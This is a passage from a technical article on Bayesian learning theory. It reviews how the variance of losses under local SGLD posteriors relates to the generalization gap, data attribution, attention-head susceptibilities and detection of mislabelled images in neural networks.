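Such exact balance is unusual, because a typical sample mean of about 0.03 would strongly favour one of the two values. The example still shows that a flat heat-capacity curve does not rule out competing explanations of the data. In the opposite case, a difference of 5.9 in H, spread evenly over 1,000 points, would add 8.7 to Var(H) but less than 0.01 to V.

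### Bayesian specific heat in radial basis function networks

The search for peaks in the total variance began a decade before Plummer's papers. In 2015, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada presented *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning* at a Japanese artificial intelligence conference. They wanted to find the smallest sample that reveals a structure. The paper introduced the "Bayesian specific heat", which is C, the rate at which the mean total loss rises with temperature, and derived its limit λ from Watanabe's expansion.

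Their model was a radial basis function network, which fits a curve by adding bell-shaped bumps, each with a height, a width and a centre. The true curve had two bumps, and the researchers generated 100 data sets of 101 points with very low noise (standard deviation 0.001). They calculated C over a wide range of β using exchange Monte Carlo, which swaps states between temperatures. Lowering β amounts to assuming noisier measurements, so the horizontal axis was the effective amount of data, nβ divided by the noise variance.

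With two bumps in the model, C had three plateaus separated by rapid changes. Tokuda and colleagues compare the plateaus to the three states of matter. On the lowest plateau, the data barely constrain the parameters. On the middle one, the posterior uses both bumps redundantly to describe a single one, and on the highest it separates the two. The last change came at an effective amount of about 10⁴, where the free energy also began to favour the two-bump model over the one-bump model. The one-bump model showed only the earlier change, which Tokuda and colleagues attribute to the prior.

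The transition at 10⁴ corresponds to β ≈ 10⁻⁴. At such a high temperature the term β²ν′(β) is very small, so C measures λ with little error.

Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020), in *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference*, developed the idea by removing the noise from the energy. They replaced the squared errors on the data with the squared difference between the true and fitted curves, and sampled at 400 noise levels. When the true curve had one bump, C of the three-parameter one-bump model rose from 0 to a peak, then fell to 1.5, half the number of parameters. When it had two strongly overlapping bumps, C of the two-bump model peaked and fell to 1.5, then peaked again and fell to 3. The model with the lowest free energy changed close to each peak, first from no bumps to one and then from one to two.

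The middle plateau shows that C can reflect the number of parameters in use rather than the number available. The model has six parameters, but while the data support only one of its two bumps, the other can have almost no effect. For example, it can lie outside the measured interval or be so narrow that it misses every measured point. The data then barely constrain its parameters, and they contribute little to C.

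The peak where the data first overcome the prior does not require two competing regions. In the normal model with variance 1 and a normal prior of variance v₀, let u = nβv₀, and let a be the squared distance between the sample mean and the prior mean, divided by v₀. Then

C = ½u²/(1 + u)² + au²/(1 + u)³

If the sample mean is three prior standard deviations from the prior mean, a = 9. C rises to about 1.57 near u = 2.4 and then falls to ½, although the posterior is normal at every temperature. The peak occurs because the posterior's centre moves away from the prior mean.

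*Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020), a revised version of the 2020 work, maps the peaks as the two bumps move apart. The peaks merge once each centre is about 0.8 from the midpoint. Beyond that distance, data good enough to reveal any bump reveal both. Kyushu University's *計測データの量や質に対するベイズ推定のスケーリング則を解明* (2022), a press release on the version published in *Physical Review Research*, suggests using the result to decide how much data an experiment needs and how precise they must be.

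These are not phase transitions in the usual physical sense, which requires the number of parameters to grow without limit. The broad peak in the two-region example is better described as a crossover, the physicists' word for a smooth change between two regimes. *Minimum required data amount in Bayesian inference*, a related talk by Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, lists both terms as keywords.

With noisy data, C can again differ from λ. Tokuda and colleagues repeated the calculation on 100 noisy data sets. The average C matched the noise-free curve at every assumed precision when the fitted model was locally regular, and even when one bump was fitted to two overlapping ones. In other cases, it rose above the curve once the assumed precision reached the true precision. The formula C = λ + β²ν′(β) predicts this pattern, since ν′ is zero in regular models but can be positive in singular ones.

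Their own derivation explains the excess differently. It splits C into the noise-free part and several noise terms, one of which is very nearly β²V, and takes the others to be zero on average. For the normal model with a flat prior at β = 1, this would make C about 1.5 on average, but C is exactly ½ for every data set. The derivation treats posterior averages as independent of the noise, although the posterior depends on the noisy data. The dropped terms, which include the covariances between different data points, together cancel the excess.

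## What these variances show about a trained network

Sampling the whole posterior is feasible for a model with a few parameters, but not for a network with millions of weights. Training also produces a single set of weights, w*, rather than a distribution. To measure V, ν or C for such a network, researchers define a distribution around w* and sample from it, and the results depend heavily on how they define it.

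### A posterior around one set of weights

The usual choice is

p(w) ∝ exp(−βH(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where H is the total loss on the n training examples. The second term pulls w back towards the trained weights with strength γ. Mathematically this is a tempered posterior whose prior is a normal distribution around w*, with variance 1/γ in every direction. It is an unusual prior, because w* already depends on the data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) used this construction to estimate λ near a trained network, and most later work follows it.

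Researchers sample from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011. It consists of ordinary training steps with added noise. The chain starts at w*, and each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)[βG(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε z

Here ε is the step size and z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. G(w) estimates the gradient of H by summing the loss gradients over a random minibatch of m examples and multiplying by n/m.

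The experimenter chooses β and γ. In practice, researchers tune the product nβ, which acts as the effective number of training examples. In the main ImageNet experiment of *The Loss Kernel*, nβ is 20. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so β is about 0.000016, which corresponds to a very high temperature.

### Three estimates from one chain

A single chain is enough to estimate V, ν and C:

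1. Run the chain from w*, discard the early steps, and keep T sets of weights.
2. Compute the loss on every training example for each set. This gives a table with n rows and T columns.
3. Take the variance of each row and add up the n variances. The sum estimates V, and β/2 times the sum estimates ν.
4. Add up each column, which gives T values of H. Their variance times β² estimates C.

The column sums also give the usual estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is the average of β(H − H(w*)). Plummer's estimator of ν uses the column sums too, so it gives a multiple of C.

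For a large training set, one can use k randomly chosen examples, as long as they stay the same throughout the chain. Multiplying the sum of their variances by n/k gives an unbiased estimate of V. To estimate C, one multiplies the variances by n/k and the covariances between different examples by n(n − 1)/(k(k − 1)), then adds them all. Estimating H from a new minibatch at every step would be a mistake, because differences between minibatches would count as fluctuations in H.

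### How the settings bias the estimates

The biases are easiest to see when the average loss is quadratic. Suppose it has curvature h in some direction, and write Λ = nβh + γ. The target distribution then has variance 1/Λ in that direction. A long chain with a fixed step size instead has variance

(1/Λ) × (1 + εS/4) / (1 − εΛ/4)

where S is the variance that the choice of minibatch adds to βG. The denominator comes from the step size. It makes the chain too wide, and the chain diverges once εΛ reaches 4. Minibatch noise widens the chain further, and since S is roughly proportional to 1/m, larger minibatches reduce this effect. If the variance is too large by a factor f, the direction's contribution to ν is too large by about f and its contribution to C by f².

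*Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proves that averages over the chain converge to the correct values when the step size decreases suitably. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) derives the bias and variance of these averages. But network experiments normally keep the step size fixed, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that neural networks do not usually satisfy the assumptions behind convergence results.

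If the chain stops too early, V and C come out too small. The chain takes about 2/(εΛ) steps to lose its dependence on its starting point, so it spreads most slowly where both the curvature and the pull-back are weak. V and C can also come out too large if training ended before the loss reached a minimum, because the chain then drifts downhill and the drift is counted as variance. This drift lowers many losses together, so it inflates C more than V.

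The pull-back lowers both ν and C even with a perfect sampler. Let a = nβh/Λ be the data's share of Λ. Without the pull-back, each direction in a realizable regular model should contribute ½ to both ν and C. With it, each direction contributes about a/2 to ν and a²/2 to C, or 0.25 and 0.125 if the data and the pull-back have equal weight. So a difference between ν and C in a localized chain is not evidence of a singularity. In the ImageNet experiment, γ was 4,000, so the data and the pull-back have equal weight only in directions with a curvature of 200. In flatter directions, the pull-back mostly determines the width.

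With the pull-back, V also no longer gives the gap between training and generalization error. In the normal model with unknown mean and variance 1, with w* set to the sample mean, n times the gap between the two Gibbs losses averages exactly 1 for every γ when the model is correct. But βV is about a, which goes to zero as γ grows. The centre of the distribution is already fitted to the training data, and V measures only how much further the distribution can adapt. Watanabe's gap formula does not apply here because it requires a prior chosen without looking at the data.

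Chains of this kind recover some information. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the local geometry is known. The best was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. The benchmark concerns λ, which describes how the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks, so a sampler could do well on it and still give inaccurate variances for individual examples.

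Shirodkar proposes obtaining λ, its multiplicity and ν from a network's forward and backward passes, without any sampling. The method for ν relies on the one-dimensional results, so it can't yet replace measuring V in a general network.

### The Langevin functional variance

Okuno and Yano made the most direct attempt to predict a network's gap from V. They sampled at β = 1 with gradients from the full data set, and used an ordinary prior centred at zero instead of a term that pulls the weights back to w*. They call the resulting estimate of V the Langevin functional variance.

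In the theorem for overparameterized linear regression, the difference between the average of V and the gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, whatever the number of coefficients. The earlier regression example with a misleading prior is an exception.

Okuno and Yano first tested the Langevin version on simulated regressions with 1.5 coefficients per data point and 50 sets of outcomes for each setting. They varied how quickly the singular values of the input matrix decline, and compared the results with a version of Takeuchi's trace adapted to overparameterized models. These are the results at the largest sample sizes, with standard deviations:

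| Singular values | n | Actual gap | Langevin estimate | Takeuchi's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal, the rest zero | 400 | 9.09 | 8.95 ± 0.74 | 9.54 ± 0.77 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 800 | 4.46 | 4.34 ± 0.31 | 788 ± 39 |
| Proportional to 1/√i | 800 | 43.46 | 39.42 ± 2.05 | 721 ± 38 |

Takeuchi's trace roughly counts the directions in which the inputs vary at all, so it fails when the inputs vary only slightly in most directions. V weights each direction by how much the data determine it. The theorem doesn't cover the last row, because the total variance of the inputs keeps growing with n. The Langevin estimate for that row was 26% too low at n = 200 and 9% too low at n = 800.

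In a timing test with 100 data points and 2,000 coefficients, the Langevin method took 5.3 seconds and exact sampling took 18.9. More importantly, the Langevin method also works for models whose posterior has no formula.

Okuno and Yano then applied the method to networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. The data came from a smooth function of 5, 10 or 15 inputs plus noise of variance 1. For each setting they averaged the estimate over 25 trained networks and the actual gap over 200. With 100 hidden units, the results were:

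| Inputs | Weights | n | Langevin estimate | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 700 | 50 | 3.50 ± 1.13 | 5.84 |
| 5 | 700 | 500 | 8.42 ± 1.18 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 700 | 1,000 | 9.99 ± 1.32 | 9.80 |
| 15 | 1,700 | 50 | 6.23 ± 1.65 | 15.55 |
| 15 | 1,700 | 500 | 24.68 ± 2.07 | 30.86 |
| 15 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 30.25 ± 2.21 | 31.82 |

The published formula for the gap averages over the data points, but values of this size are plausible only as sums over all n points.

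The estimates are too low by about half at n = 50 and much closer at n = 1,000. Okuno and Yano attribute the improvement to the sample size, but the length of the chain may explain part of it. Every chain had 3,000 steps of the same size. With those settings, a chain can spread fully only in directions with a curvature above about 1.3 at n = 50 and about 0.07 at n = 1,000, so it explores many more directions with the larger sample.

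The estimate's dependence on network width is another reason for caution. With 15 inputs and 1,000 data points, the actual gap was almost the same for 50, 100 and 150 hidden units (31.7, 31.8 and 31.9), but the estimate rose from 25.4 to 30.3 to 32.8. The close match for the widest network is therefore partly a coincidence.

V estimates the gap for random draws from a posterior, but the actual gaps in the table are for single trained networks. In linear regression the two gaps are equal, because the spread of the posterior adds the same amount to the training and generalization errors. They are also equal to leading order in regular models, if training reaches the minimum.

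In singular models, the trained model's gap can differ from the posterior's. In the earlier model with mean w², variance 1 and true mean 0, training to the minimum sets w² to the sample mean if that is positive, and to zero otherwise. The trained model's gap is 0.5/n on average, while the posterior's gap at β = 1 is 2ν/n = 0.346/n. Even a perfect estimate of V would therefore underestimate the trained model's gap by 31%.

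Some of the networks in these simulations were also far from fully trained. Okuno and Yano used 0.3n steps of gradient descent, which is only 15 steps at n = 50.

The last experiment used seven real regression data sets with 208 to 949 points and networks with 700 to 1,800 weights. Adding the Langevin estimate to the training loss gave values from 2% below to 34% above the tenfold cross-validation loss. Across the seven data sets, these values had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the cross-validation loss, compared with −0.75 for the training loss alone.

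But the cross-validation losses are probably too low. Okuno and Yano started each fold's training from weights already fitted to the whole data set, including the held-out points. Three of the seven cross-validation losses were below ½, which on their scale is the average training error of the original network. They also left out a few folds in which training was unstable. The experiment supports using V to rank problems by difficulty more than it supports the size of the estimates.

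V can be much smaller than the number of weights. The estimate for the network with 1,700 weights was about 30, while a realizable regular model with 1,700 parameters would have V ≈ 1,700 at β = 1. V also depends on the noise in the data and on how far the chain has spread, so the estimate doesn't mean that the network uses 30 parameters.

### Covariances between training examples and queries

Since 2025, researchers have sampled the same covariances in much larger networks, usually to answer questions other than the size of the gap. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, wanted to know which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. Their measure of the influence of training example i on a query is

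−Cov(loss on i, loss on the query)

This is the rate at which the average loss on the query changes as example i gains weight. A negative value means the example helps. Kreer and colleagues use a rectangular block of the covariance matrix, with training examples as rows and queries as columns, rather than the variances that make up V.

The classical influence function addresses the same question for the single best set of weights. It requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible in a singular model, so researchers commonly add a constant to the matrix's diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that, near a quadratic minimum, the leading term of their covariance is this modified influence function, with γ as the constant.

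Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining a ResNet-9 image classifier, which has about 2 million weights, 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on the test images. The covariances performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, with slightly better results for small subsets and slightly worse results for large ones. However, this correlation varied a lot for all the methods when the whole experiment was repeated. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the correlation is an unreliable score or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

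The results for language models are weaker. For Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters that Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the best correlation they found in a wide search over β, γ and the step size was 0.11. EK-FAC reached 0.22, and simply comparing the gradients of the two examples reached 0.20. The researchers attribute the difference to the sampling, which they expect to improve.

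The evidence for Pythia-2.8B consists of examples rather than retraining scores. Losses on words with related meanings tended to rise and fall together, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". For the largest Pythia models, computing the covariances was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, partly because the timing runs used short chains of 500 steps, with a step size of 0.000005 and γ = 300. With plain SGLD steps, a chain would need about 1,300 steps to lose its dependence on its starting point in a direction without curvature, so these chains may not have sampled the distribution that defines the influence.

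*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same local covariances to look for anomalous behaviour in networks.

### Row sums and attention heads

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how parts of a small language model respond when the training data change, for example when they contain more computer code. The response, which they call a susceptibility, is minus the covariance between the overall loss, as one component's weights vary, and the change in loss from the new data. The change in data can be as small as extra emphasis on a single token, the unit of text that the model predicts.

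If the component is the whole network, the susceptibility of token i is the average of the entire covariance matrix minus the average of row i. The row sums add up to Var(H), so this method breaks down the heat capacity by token. Of these network methods, only this one corresponds to C and not to V. The variance of a token's own loss is only one of the n terms in its row.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They interpret a negative susceptibility, relative to the average token, as a sign that a head helps predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that the head suppresses it. Some heads had positive susceptibilities on repeated phrases.

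They then looked for patterns across 20,000 tokens from each data set. A single pattern explained 95% of the variance among the heads in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the responses of different heads to the same tokens are almost perfectly correlated, apart from their signs. The analysis still separated induction heads, which continue phrases that appeared earlier in the text, from heads that predict common short sequences. Earlier studies had identified both groups by other methods, which provides an independent check on this result. But some of the finer distinctions between heads depend on the last few percent of the variance, where sampling errors matter most.

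### The full matrix and its diagonal

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland) uses the whole covariance matrix for a chosen set of inputs, usually after converting it to correlations. It treats two inputs as similar if small changes in the weights affect their losses in the same way.

A two-layer transformer was first trained on both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were much larger. This would be expected if the network solves the two tasks with separate mechanisms, although the mechanisms were not identified.

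The second network was Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Among 10,000 validation images, those with highly correlated losses often belonged to related categories, such as different breeds of dog. The grouping depended on γ, the strength of the pull-back, which the researcher chooses to set the scale at which the matrix describes the network. With a weak pull-back, images of similar colour were close together, and with a stronger one the categories became clearer.

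Some of the correlations have little to do with what the network has learned. Noise in the weights of the final layer moves the losses on all images with the same label up or down together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland could recover the labels perfectly after ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network, so they did not count images with the same label as neighbours in their maps.

The diagonal of the matrix, which V uses, gave the clearest result. The researchers assigned wrong labels to 1,000 ImageNet training images and trained the network until it converged. The loss on these images had an average variance of 2.138, compared with 1.112 for normal images. Ranking images by this variance alone would place a randomly chosen mislabelled image above a normal one about 96% of the time. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it, and small changes in the weights easily disturb that fit.

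This experiment comes closest to a direct estimate of ν in a large network. If the normal images are typical of the training set, ν is about (20/2) × 1.112 ≈ 11 at this temperature and pull-back. The same numbers imply a gap of βV/n ≈ 0.000017 between training and generalization loss, which is almost certainly far smaller than the network's real gap. Each image has a weight of only 0.000016 in the distribution that the chain samples, so removing one would hardly change that distribution, whereas training gave every image its full weight. The variances are useful for comparing images within one experiment, but their total doesn't predict how well the network generalizes.

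### Whether trained weights are posterior samples

A broader objection to all these methods is that gradient descent searches for weights with a low loss and does not draw them from a posterior, so a theory of Bayesian learning may not apply to the trained network.

One reply is that the methods do not need w* to be a posterior sample. The local distribution perturbs the network, and the covariances describe how the network responds at any point in training. This is a good defence of using them for data attribution or for detecting memorized examples. But it does not connect them to the generalization gap, because Watanabe's formulas concern predictions made from a posterior.

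The results also apply only to the neighbourhood of w*. A different training run may reach a solution that makes different predictions. If the full posterior gives both solutions substantial probability, the differences between their predictions add to V, but a chain around one solution misses that contribution. Missing the copies of a solution that arise from reordering hidden units does not affect the estimate of V, because they make identical predictions.

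Another reply is that training with stochastic gradients approximates Bayesian inference. Kreer and colleagues expect their method to predict retraining well if this is true. Their results on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because EK-FAC did about as well without any Bayesian assumption. When the loss is quadratic and the prior is weak, the minimum of the loss is also the posterior mean, so changing an example's weight in the loss moves both equally. The covariances can then predict the effect of retraining even though the trained network's parameters are not a random draw from the posterior.

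One could also treat the networks from many training runs as a kind of posterior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) takes this view but warns that the covariance has a different meaning than in Bayesian inference. It describes how much the predictions vary among solutions that all minimize the training loss, rather than uncertainty about unseen data. For example, in linear regression with more data points than coefficients, gradient descent reaches the same solution from every starting point if the inputs vary in every direction. The covariance across runs is then zero, while the posterior covariance is positive.
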